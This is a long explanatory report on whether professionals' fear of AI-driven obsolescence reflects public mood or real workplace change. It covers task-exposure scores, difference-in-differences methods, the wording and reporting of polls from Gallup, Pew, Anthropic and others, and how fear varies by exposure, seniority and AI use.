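# Experts' Fear of Being Made Obsolete by AI: Public Opinion or a Measured Change in Professional Life?

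## What the question asks, and what would count as an answer

Fear of obsolescence is the belief that artificial intelligence (AI) will make one's own skill or job unnecessary, or much less valued, whether or not one has lost any work yet. It matters most to experts, people who make their living from a skill that takes years to learn, such as engineers, mathematicians, radiologists and translators. The current wave of worry began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text and can write, translate and produce code on request. By late 2026 the strongest models carry out long tasks with little supervision and often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

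Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI does not match the layoff figures. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, yet the researchers found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. But some professionals, including mathematicians, say their work has already changed beyond recognition.

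Most of the national data on this are American and may not apply to other countries. In Hartley and colleagues' 2025 surveys, about 40% or more of workers in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia used generative AI at work, compared with less than 25% in Italy, Canada and Japan.

### Four things that people call obsolescence

The plainest meaning of obsolescence is losing a job, as when an employer lets a translator go because software now does the translating. Economists call a worker's move from a job into unemployment or out of the labour force a separation, and they can count separations using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Layoff figures cover only this meaning of obsolescence.

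Employers can also shrink a profession without dismissing anyone, by leaving junior posts empty. The people who lose out never held the job, so layoff counts don't include them. They may not show up in an occupation's unemployment rate either. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) point out in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that many young entrants have no previous occupation on record in the household survey, and that some leave the labour force instead of looking for work. Displacement, the loss of a job or of the chance of one because AI does the work, includes these people.

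Pay can fall while a profession grows. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. The number of these clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the tasks that needed the most training and left the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In Autor and Thompson's later figures, taxi drivers similarly became more numerous while their relative pay fell, and proofreaders became fewer while their relative pay rose.

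Autor and Thompson attribute this to changes in who can enter the occupation. When a machine takes the hard part of a job, people without the old training can do what remains, and more of them compete for it. When a machine takes the easy part, the remaining work demands more skill and fewer people qualify. They assume in their model that each worker must do all the remaining tasks in the occupation, and that cheaper work attracts plenty of new buyers. They concede that a lack of new buyers could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. Still, job counts alone can mislead, because a profession can add workers, as with the inventory clerks, when its skill becomes cheaper to hire.

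The hardest case to measure is one where the expert keeps the job, and perhaps the salary, while the skill at its centre loses value. A translator who spent ten years learning to translate contracts may now spend the day correcting a machine's draft. Nobody leaves a job, no vacancy disappears, and pay may take years to adjust, so evidence has to come from records of how people spend their working time, from their output (the code, papers or images they produce) and from what professionals report. These self-reports have the usual weaknesses of testimony, but they may be the earliest evidence of this kind of change.

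Someone who tells a pollster that AI will make them obsolete may mean any of these. Hartley and colleagues asked only about the chance, from 0 to 100%, "that you will lose your job due to generative AI in the next ...", which economists call a subjective job-loss probability. A radiologist who expects to stay employed but lose the skilled part of the work to AI could truthfully answer zero.

### What each description predicts

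If the fear is mainly opinion, which polls record and the press amplifies, it should rise and fall with the news and shift when pollsters reword the question. A worker's daily tasks should matter little, so a roofer and a translator who read the same headlines should be about equally afraid.

If the fear reflects a measured change in professional life, it should be highest in the occupations where AI does most of the work. Hiring, pay, the mix of tasks, or output should also have changed there. A rise in layoffs would also be evidence, but the fear could have a basis in fact without one.

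These tests do not fully separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of AI itself. Exposed workers might be more afraid simply because journalists write more about programmers than about roofers. The timing of a rise in fear is also weak evidence. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that fears of losing a job to AI grew among US household heads between December 2024 and December 2025, but either alarming headlines or better models could have caused that increase.

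The fear can reflect both a general mood and a real change in professional life. Hartley and colleagues found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI put their chance of losing their job at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed occupations. This five-point gap is in the direction we would expect if the fear reflected a real change. But 16% is high for people whose work AI touches less, and a general mood would explain it better than their tasks would.

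A fear can also be a correct forecast before any loss occurs. An engineer who said in 2025 that AI would take their job by 2027 was not proved wrong by still having it in 2026. Until March 2026, Hartley and colleagues put their question only to people who used AI at work. That month they began asking everyone, so the two-year window for the average across all workers does not end until March 2028. They say they cannot yet tell whether workers are foreseeing real displacement or misreading their own experience with AI.

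Some forecasts can already be checked. The consulting firm McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to reduce head count at their organisations over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Yet 39% of respondents in 2026 expected cuts in the year ahead. The 2025 forecast was poor, though it concerned organisations over one year, not individual workers over two.

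### Exposure and observed exposure

To test either description, researchers need an estimate of how much of a job AI could do. Many take it from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* rates each task by whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

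A task counts as directly exposed (E1) if the model alone would be enough. It counts as exposed with tools (E2) if someone would first have to build additional software around the model. All other tasks are unexposed. With E1 and E2 standing for shares of an occupation's tasks, Eloundou and colleagues computed three scores:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Most later work uses β, which counts tasks that need extra software at half weight, because building that software takes further investment. By this score, about 19% of US workers were in occupations where more than half of the tasks were exposed.

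Human raters gave interpreters and translators an α of 76.5% and a β of 82.4%. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation, and the scores fit a split of 13 tasks directly exposed, 2 exposed with tools and 2 unexposed. Counting only the directly exposed tasks gives 13/17, or 76.5%, and adding half of the two tool-dependent tasks gives 14/17, or 82.4%.

That number is about speed. A translator who works twice as fast may earn more, or clients may need half as many translators, and Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the two. Their raters knew language models well but did not come from the full range of occupations they were judging, and they were judging the technology of early 2023. The results also depended on the rater. OpenAI's GPT-4, which rated the same tasks, marked everything mathematicians do as directly exposed, while the human raters put mathematicians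 at 100% only on ζ, the most generous score.

Massenkoff and McCrory built observed exposure to measure what people actually use AI for. They matched records of the use of Claude, Anthropic's own model, from August and November 2025 to O\*NET tasks. A task counts as covered if a language model could feasibly speed it up and the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Use in which Claude does the whole task gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the value of a covered task as 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated share). An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

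People use Claude for some translation and interpreting tasks much more than others. According to Singulariki's *Interpreters and Translators*, a compilation of public data on the occupation, about 45% of the Claude conversations that match the occupation are for rewriting written material in another language, and about 20% are for proofreading and revising translations. Live interpreting accounts for about 2%, and discussing requirements and fees with clients for 0.4%. In about 57% of the conversations, people handed the task over to Claude.

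Suppose, for illustration, that members of the occupation spend on average 60% of their time translating and revising text and 40% on everything else, and that only the text work has enough AI use to count as covered. Each covered task is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.79, and the occupation scores 0.6 × 0.79, or about 47%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 82%. A court interpreter who never works with written text gets the same score as a translator of manuals, because the score is an average for the whole occupation.

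The gap between the two measures is often wider than this. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure 33%. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a human check can all stop AI from being used for a task it could do. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%.

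Observed exposure is also limited, because it covers only one company's products and tracks tasks rather than the people doing them. A manager who has Claude translate a German contract raises the translators' score just as a translator would. The manager's use may be stronger evidence of displacement, since the manager did without a translator.

Across 756 occupations, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between Eloundou and colleagues' score and observed exposure. Some of that agreement is built in, because observed exposure counts a task's use only if the task is theoretically feasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) likewise objects that a score combining feasibility and usage data cannot serve as independent evidence that people have adopted AI.

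### Difference-in-differences

An exposure score describes an occupation at one moment, so researchers have to follow occupations over time to find out whether AI changed anything. Other things change during that time too. If employers hire fewer technical writers after 2022, AI may be the reason, but so may high interest rates. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing how outcomes changed in more exposed and less exposed occupations after a given date, usually the release of ChatGPT. The figures below are invented.

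| Occupation | Exposure | Yearly hires per 1,000 workers, before | Yearly hires per 1,000 workers, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | 80% | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Roofers | 10% | 180 | 160 | −20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | | −30 |

Hiring of technical writers fell by 50. Hiring of roofers, whose work a language model can hardly touch, fell by 20 over the same period, so the method treats 20 of the writers' 50 as the general slowdown and leaves 30 that may be due to AI. With many occupations, researchers such as Hartley and colleagues fit an equation instead:

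outcome = occupation's usual level + effect of the month + b × (exposure × after) + error

Here "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and b is the number of interest. In the table, a difference of −30 goes with a 70-point difference in exposure, so b is −30 / 0.7, or about −43. Ten more points of exposure would go with about four fewer hires per 1,000 workers.

All of this assumes that without AI both occupations would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two moved in parallel before the release. If publishers were already cutting back on writers in 2021, the figure of 30 is suspect.

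Unemployment figures from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) show why the second row of the table is needed. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. The first figure alone would suggest that AI had done damage, but the rise was slightly smaller in the most exposed group.

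The choice of exposure score can matter as much as the outcome data. IZA World of Labor, a publication on labour economics, describes a test in which different AI models rated the same occupational information. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. Higher exposure predicted job losses under one model's ratings and job gains under another's.

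Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their comparison would detect a gap in unemployment of about one percentage point, so it could miss a smaller one. It would also show no effect if AI eliminated the same number of jobs among writers as among roofers, because the two changes would cancel out.

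## How surveys measure and report the fear

Polls cited as evidence of this fear give figures from about 3% to 79%, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. Some ask workers about their own job, while others ask all adults about every job in the country. Pollsters also disagree about which answers to count as fear.

### Gallup's obsolescence series

The polling company Gallup has asked American workers about obsolescence since 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Its interviewers read out a list of misfortunes and ask whether the worker is worried about each one "happening to you, personally, in the near future". The item on obsolescence in Gallup (2023) is "that your job will become obsolete because of technology". The other items are being laid off, lower wages, shorter hours, reduced benefits and the company moving jobs overseas. Workers can answer only "worried" or "not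 worried".

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about obsolescence | 13% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 22% | 20% | 27% |

Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the series most recently jumped seven points in a year. That took it to its highest level so far, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026).

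The samples are small. In 2023 Gallup surveyed 1,014 adults by telephone, but only 491 had a job, so the margin of error for workers was plus or minus five percentage points. With about 500 workers in each year, a change between two years has to reach roughly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both seven-point rises narrowly exceed that threshold. The two-point dip between 2023 and 2025 does not, so it isn't evidence that workers had become less afraid. The 2026 poll was slightly larger, with 1,200 adults, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

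Almost all of the 2021–2023 rise came from college graduates, the group to which most experts belong. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* puts the worried share of graduates at 8% in 2021 and 20% in 2023, while workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. That 24% combines 16% among people with some college education and 32% among those who had at most finished high school, a group of only 78 respondents. Astro Awani reports that 29% of graduates and 25% of other workers were worried by August 2026. Graduates were about a third as likely to worry as other workers in 2021, but the four-point gap in 2026 is too small to establish that they now worry more.

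Of the six worries on the list, only fear of obsolescence rose by a statistically significant amount between 2021 and 2023, so general gloom about work does not explain the 2023 result. Fear of layoffs stood at 20% in 2023, well below the 31% of August 2009, just after the financial crisis. By August 2026, fear of layoffs had reached 24%, according to Sputnik, so part of the latest rise in fear of obsolescence may reflect wider unease about jobs.

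Because the item does not mention AI, a warehouse worker thinking of robots counts the same as a translator thinking of ChatGPT. The item also does not define "obsolete", so the answers can cover more than job loss.

### The main questions side by side

Gallup also runs a much larger quarterly survey of employees. It asks them how likely their current job is to disappear within five years because of "new technology, automation, robots or AI" (quoted in O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*). In February 2026, 18% of workers called this very or somewhat likely, up from 15% in 2025. Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, puts the figure at 23% in organisations that have adopted AI.

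Two widely quoted polls produced much higher numbers. Anthropic (2026) showed nearly 52,000 Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI, and 64% were worried about job loss, a larger share than for any other harm. ETS (2026), an educational testing organisation, found that 58% of American workers fear becoming obsolete. *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2026) describes the same 58% as fearing this "because they lack needed skills". Workers can have that fear without expecting AI to do their jobs, since they could also be replaced by a younger colleague who knows the new software.

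Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup and Bentley University's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked respondents for a forecast about the whole country. The polling firm Verasight, in *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job*, asked respondents about their own jobs in a single year. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' words.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Respondents | Date | Horizon | Result |
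|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, for Gallup | Own job eliminated because of "new technology, automation, robots or AI" | 23,717 employees, random panel | February 2026 | 5 years | 18% very or somewhat likely |
| Verasight | "concerned about AI taking your job in 2026" | 1,000 adults | December 2025 to January 2026 | 1 year | 23% very or somewhat concerned |
| Saad, for Gallup | Own job "will become obsolete because of technology" | Workers among 1,200 adults | August 2026 | "near future" | 27% worried |
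| ETS | Becoming obsolete for lack of needed skills | 15,357 adults, online | August to September 2025 | Future workforce | 58% of workers afraid |
| Anthropic | Job loss, on a list of 20 harms from AI | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, online panel | November to December 2025 | None stated | 64% worried |
| Pew Research Center | AI's effect on the number of US jobs | 3,488 adults, random panel | June 2026 | 20 years | 71% expect fewer |
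| Gallup and Bentley University | AI's effect on the number of US jobs | US adults | 2026 | 10 years | 79% expect fewer |

### What moves the number

The choice of which answers count as worried can by itself move a survey's result by more than 40 points. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that in most rounds of Gallup's employee survey, 3% to 4% of workers called the loss of their job within five years "very likely". Adding those who answered "somewhat likely" brings the figure to 18% or 19% in early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that half of workers in the 2025 survey chose "not at all likely". If Gallup counted every answer above that one, it could report that nearly half of workers see some chance of losing their job to technology. Anthropic used a similarly broad cut-off, counting as worried anyone who chose one of the top four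 points on a five-point scale of worry.

People are also much more pessimistic about jobs nationally than about their own. In a March 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, which O'Brien and Sanders describe, about six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years. Yet about seven in ten of those with a job were "not very" or "not at all" concerned about their own. The two views are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten over 20 years, the 71% who told Pew Research Center they expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten jobs would still exist.

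Questions about worry also get different results from questions about likelihood. Verasight found 23% concerned about losing a job to AI in 2026, while 18% of Gallup's employees thought such a loss likely within five years. The one-year figure should be the lower of the two, because anyone who loses a job in 2026 has also lost it within five years. The most likely reason it is higher is that people worry about events they do not expect. A parent with a mortgage, for example, may worry about losing a job even if they think the risk is only one in twenty.

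The Verasight figure also understates concern among workers, because 28% of its respondents had no job. Among those who did, about 32% were concerned (23.1 / 71.9). Anthropic's survey likewise included anyone aged 16 or over, even retired people, who could be worried about a grandchild's prospects or about the economy.

Asking about a longer period should raise the share of people who expect job losses, but other differences between surveys can hide this effect. Gallup found a larger share expecting job losses over 10 years than Pew Research Center found over 20. However, Pew let respondents answer "not sure," and 14% did. Among Pew respondents who gave a definite forecast, about 83% expected fewer jobs, slightly more than Gallup's 79%.

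People report more harms when they can choose as many as they like. HRTech Cube's *63% Workers Say AI Will Make the Workplace Feel Less Human* summarises a survey of 1,003 employed adults in which 29% named job loss as their concern. The shares for the five listed concerns add up to exactly 100%, as they would if each respondent could choose only one. Someone worried about both surveillance and job loss would have to leave one out there, but could report both to Anthropic. Anthropic warns readers not to compare its list of fears with its list of hopes, from which people could pick only three.

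Small additions to a question's wording also matter. Slides from the National Academies report that 38% of workers worry AI may make "some or all" of their job duties obsolete in the future. An accountant who expects software to take over data entry and welcomes the change could come close to agreeing.

The subject of the question accounts for far more of the gap between 18% and 64% than the way the pollster finds respondents. Gallup selects people at random. Anthropic used the online panel of the polling company YouGov, whose members sign up themselves, and weighted their answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race. Weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out, such as an interest in technology, and Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 points covers only chance. But Pew also recruits its panel at random, and its question about the country produced a higher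 figure than Anthropic's.

Choices about how to measure and report the fear can reverse a finding. In Anthropic's poll, people who use AI most at work are less worried than others, but in Gallup's employee survey they are more worried.

### Forecasts by AI researchers and economists

Pew Research Center surveys in 2024 found that AI experts were less pessimistic about jobs than the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August and, between August and October, 1,013 people in the United States whose work or research concerns AI. Over the next 20 years, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Another 19% of the experts expected more jobs.

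The models of 2024 could do much less than those of late 2026, and the public's figure has since risen to 71%. The AI researchers may have changed their minds too, so the 25-point gap from 2024 may not hold now.

Prominent economists have become more outspoken. In July 2026, a group of economists and technology leaders told governments, companies and the public to prepare for AI's effects on the economy (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). The warning carries weight because of who issued it, but its supporters chose to join, so their number can't be used to estimate how many economists agree, as a poll could. The word "could" in the title also leaves open how likely large-scale job displacement is.

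These are forecasts about other people's jobs. Pew asked AI researchers about employment in the United States, and the economists were writing about the whole economy. An AI researcher who expects less work for translators could give Pew the same answer whether they feel secure in their own job or expect AI to take over AI research first. So the 39% is not a measure of the fear that engineers, radiologists or mathematicians have for their own skills.

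It is also not obvious whose forecast deserves more trust, because displacement depends on both what the next models will be able to do and what clients will accept. AI researchers know more about the models, but a translator knows which clients will accept an unchecked machine draft and which need somebody to take responsibility for a contract.

### From questionnaire to headline

Journalists often drop the details that separate these questions. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of respondents were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to New India Abroad. Davis (2025), in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, described the poll as one of more than 4,000 "U.S. workers", although the 4,446 respondents were adults in general. eWeek ran a similar headline, *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*. A reader could easily conclude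 that seven in ten Americans expect to lose their own job.

News outlets can also report answers to the same question in opposite ways. In January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer put Gallup's 2025 employee figures under the heading "Few workers are concerned about AI replacing them". After the February survey, SAN published *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, whose headline continues "They're afraid it will replace them". Gallup's figure on replacement had risen from 15% to 18%. Half of employees used AI, but nothing in the poll suggests that this half was afraid.

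Coverage of the obsolescence series in 2023 had similar problems. The Star ran the headline *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023), although only one in five of those workers was worried and Gallup's own report called the fear "uncommon". NYSSCPA's *Poll* (2023), from the New York accountants' society, attributed the 22% figure for all workers to graduates. It also described the graduates' rise from 8% to 20% as "12 percent", when it was 12 percentage points, or 150%. Fortune (2023) wrote that Gallup had polled 1,000 workers, about twice the real number. Gallup also misdescribed its own results in a 2026 headline about workers fearing the loss of their jobs. The question was about jobs becoming obsolete, and a separate item covered layoffs.

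Some stories link AI to answers from survey questions that did not mention it. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, draw on a survey of 5,062 adults from the autumn of 2026 about whether people who want work can find it. They suggest that fear of AI "may" already be shaking people's confidence, but high interest rates or a general hiring slowdown would also lower it. The headline of Hale (2026), *‘The world of work is changing fast’*, pairs low confidence in job security with persistent worry about AI.

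Articles about the ETS figure changed what it appeared to measure and how recent it seemed. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) put a fear of lacking skills under a headline about AI, though the article mentions skills and cites inexperience with AI as one reason workers gave. HRD's *What's 'FOBO'?* (short for "fear of becoming obsolete") reported in August 2026 that more than half of workers "now" feel this way. ETS gives the survey dates as 25 August to 10 September 2025, so the answers were nearly a year old. Gallup's measure rose by seven points in that year.

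### Trade and vendor surveys

Many of the numbers in circulation come from organisations that sell something to worried workers or their employers. ETS makes tests, and its report recommends that employers set up credential pathways and that governments fund credentials. This doesn't make the 58% false, but it gives ETS a reason to ask about missing skills rather than, for example, falling demand for the work, which credentials would not fix. Anthropic, which published a finding that daily users worry less, has an equally clear commercial interest because it sells AI.

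Reports on smaller surveys often generalize the results to groups that were not sampled. HRTech Cube's *76% of Americans Plan on Learning New AI Skills in 2026* bases its headline on 1,000 people whom the skills-assessment company Workera surveyed through the online platform Pollfish. All of them worked full-time and had a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most American adults.

Trade bodies that send a questionnaire to all members and count whatever comes back can overstate the fear if fearful members are more likely to reply. In an invented example, an association has 10,000 members, of whom 3,000 fear AI. If 10% of the fearful members reply and only 2% of the others do, the association receives 300 replies from fearful members and 140 from the others. It can truthfully announce that about 68% of respondents are afraid, although the share among its members is 30%. A larger mailing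 would not help, because both groups of replies would grow in proportion. The association would have to draw a random sample of members and follow up with those who did not answer.

High figures for a profession may still be right. ETS found the fear among 74% of technology workers and 73% of those in financial services, compared with 58% of all workers. Since everyone answered the same question in the same survey, the 16-point gap between technology workers and all workers is more informative than the 74% itself.

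### Whether news coverage causes the fear

A yearly poll cannot separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading about it, though many accounts of the 2023 rise treat the cause as known. Lydia Saad of Gallup told Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) that ChatGPT "seems like the obvious catalyst", and Marketplace's *Thanks to AI, more U.S. workers worry that technology threatens their jobs* (2023) credited AI in its title. The timing fits that explanation, and so does the concentration among graduates, whose writing and coding ChatGPT could suddenly imitate. But a lawyer who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 had probably also read that it would replace lawyers.

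An experiment can test whether reading about AI layoffs changes workers' answers about their own jobs. Researchers would randomly assign workers to read either a story about AI layoffs or an unrelated story of the same length, then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in occupation and AI use, apart from chance, so a difference in their answers would be the effect of the story. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. A lasting effect matters more for a national trend than a reaction measured five minutes after reading. A control group that reads a story about AI that doesn't mention layoffs would help distinguish fear of displacement from unease about AI in general.

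### What a good survey would ask

The two-year question from Hartley and colleagues already avoids most of these problems. It asks for a probability, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. The average answer of 20% is not a share of people, though. It could come from everyone answering 20%, or from one worker in five answering 100% and the rest answering zero.

A fuller survey would start with the chance of losing the job for any reason, and only then ask about AI. A worker who answers 25% to the first question and 20% to the second is mainly afraid of AI. One who answers 60% and 20% has other troubles. Because the question covers only job loss, experts would also need items on the remaining meanings of obsolescence, for example:

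- What is the chance that your employer will hire fewer beginners in your profession over the next two years because of AI?
- What is the chance that your main skill will earn you less in two years because AI can do the same work?
- In the past month, what share of your working time went to the tasks you trained for, and what was it a year ago?

In the last item, respondents describe their daily work, so researchers could compare it with the fear the same person expresses. Questions about the country belong at the end, where they cannot influence respondents' answers about their own jobs.

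Even large national samples contain too few members of most skilled professions to report on each one separately. An occupation that employs one worker in 10,000 would account for two or three of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed. Researchers would do better to draw random samples from licensing registers or membership lists, and to publish the response rate with the result.

Researchers should also survey the same people again after the two years. If the fear is an accurate forecast, about one in five of those who put their chance of losing their job to AI at 20% will have done so, as will about half of those who said 50%. If almost none have, workers overestimated the risk, and researchers will know by how much in each profession.

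## Which workers are most afraid, and why

Workers are more afraid of AI when it can do more of their job. Anthropic, Gallup and a survey in four countries all found this, as we would expect if professional life were really changing. But people in the same occupation can differ widely in how afraid they are, even though they have the same exposure score. Seniority and managers explain some of that difference, and temperament probably explains some of the rest.

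### Fear rises with exposure

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) draws on December 2025 interviews in which an automated interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users open questions about their hopes and fears for AI. The interviewer did not directly ask users their occupation or whether they expected to lose their job, so the researchers had Claude infer both from the answers. A user counted as feeling threatened if they said AI was already replacing or substantially reducing their own role, or would probably do so soon.

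About a fifth of users voiced some concern about displacement, including general worries about other people's jobs. The share who felt their own role was under threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10 points of observed exposure. At that rate, computer programmers, with an observed exposure of 75%, would mention a threat to their role about 10 percentage points more often than people in an occupation where nobody uses Claude. Users in the most exposed quarter mentioned such a threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

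Counting what people mention could exaggerate this link between occupation and perceived threat. A programmer who works with Claude all day will naturally talk about work when an interviewer brings up AI, while a teacher who uses it to plan holidays may be just as worried about their job without mentioning it. Claude also inferred both a person's occupation and their sense of threat from the same text. Random errors about occupation would weaken the measured link, but if Claude was more likely to infer a threat from a vague remark when a programmer made it, those errors would strengthen it. Anthropic acknowledges that the inferences could be wrong and wants structured surveys to confirm the results.

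The users were also not typical workers. All had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part, so the study leaves out people who refuse to use AI and people who use it only through an employer. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own exposure score, which is a good reason for caution about the large productivity gains the users reported. This is less of a problem for the finding on fear, because that finding does little to promote Claude.

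Gallup's data show the same pattern without relying on Claude. Makridis matched employees in Gallup's randomly recruited panel to Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores and found that those in more exposed jobs were more likely to expect their job to disappear within five years. The gap between more and less exposed workers began to widen in the first quarter of 2026.

For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Type of work is a rough proxy for exposure to AI. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), the white-collar share of a country's workforce accounts for 91% of the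 variation in AI exposure between countries.

The Indian sample could distort this comparison, though probably only slightly, because its respondents were surveyed online, were 84% white-collar and were more concerned about automation. If the four countries supplied about equal numbers of workers, Indians made up roughly 29% of the white-collar group and 15% of the manual and service group. Even if Indians in both groups were 20 points more likely than others to expect replacement, this imbalance would explain only about 3 points of the 11.6-point gap between the classes.

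Workers who expect AI to replace them don't always fear it. Jacobs also sorted workers by what they value most in a job. Among those who expected AI to replace them, 54% of workers who mainly value status thought AI would be good for the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who work mainly for pay.

### Beginners and senior staff

In the interviews with Claude users, people early in their careers were much more likely than senior ones to feel threatened. But Claude could identify the career stage of only about half the users. It also counted people who mentioned homework as early-career, so some of that group may have been students without jobs.

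Anthropic (2026) asked people directly in a follow-up survey that began in April 2026 and found the same thing. It linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to records of how they used Claude. Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their job, and they also thought AI could already do the largest share of their tasks. People with at least 15 years of experience put that share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and knowledge of the context, and experienced respondents were especially likely to add building trust and managing people.

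Respondents were more worried about others than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those named AI as a reason, or about 4% of all respondents. Yet more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. These answers could reflect a real difference in the work, since beginners often get the tasks that are easiest to specify. Experienced people may also overrate what only they can do.

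The pattern is similar for age in the four-country survey. Among people who work mainly for pay, 38% of those aged 41 or under expected AI to replace them, compared with 23% of older workers. Jacobs notes that younger people may simply be more aware of AI.

*Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) compared how seniority and occupation relate to mentions of AI in more than 12 million reviews that American employees wrote of their employers on Glassdoor. The researchers placed each reviewer's job title on a seven-step ladder from entry level to senior executive. Each step up was associated with 45% to 116% more mentions of AI, depending on the years covered and how the occupation's exposure to AI was measured. A difference in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical gap between occupations, was associated with 50% to 80% more.

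When Keum and Wang compared only people at the same firm, the estimate for exposure fell by more than three quarters and the estimate for seniority fell by about half. Much of what looked like an effect of occupation was therefore a difference between firms. Seniority still mattered among people in the same occupation at the same firm in the same year.

Tone also varied with seniority. Senior staff mentioned AI more often in both the pros and cons boxes, but the increase was more than twice as large in the pros, and they tended to link AI to strategy and productivity. Junior staff wrote about AI more negatively and focused more on security and their own skills and careers. Keum and Wang argue that this difference is rational. Senior people decide where to use AI, do more of the work that is hard to hand over, and benefit whether AI helps their subordinates or replaces them. A junior analyst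 who doubles their output with AI, however, may only get a higher target.

The comparison with occupation, though, is based on how often people mention AI, which doesn't show whether they fear it. Only 0.91% of reviews in 2026 mentioned AI. People also choose whether to post, and an employee who has just been passed over for promotion may be unusually keen to do so. The mix of seniority among reviewers stayed stable from 2020 to 2026, so a sudden influx of enthusiastic executives is unlikely, but the juniors who post may still differ from those who don't.

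### Why frequent users can look both more and less afraid

Makridis found that in most rounds of Gallup's survey between 2023 and early 2026, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to say they were very likely to lose their job. Usually 3% to 4% of all workers said this, but the gap between frequent and less frequent users reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024, its widest.

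In *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*, the working paper behind these results, Makridis (2026) estimates that fear is 3 to 12.9 points higher among frequent users, depending on the other factors taken into account. The size of the link is uncertain, but all the estimates are positive. Hartley and colleagues also found that fear rises with hours of use.

In Anthropic's poll of the American public, by contrast, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic asked about job loss as a harm AI might do, while Gallup asked workers about their own jobs. The Indian part of the four-country survey supports this. Jacobs found that, compared with other respondents there, people who used AI at work thought their own jobs were more at risk but were less pessimistic about what AI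 would do to society.

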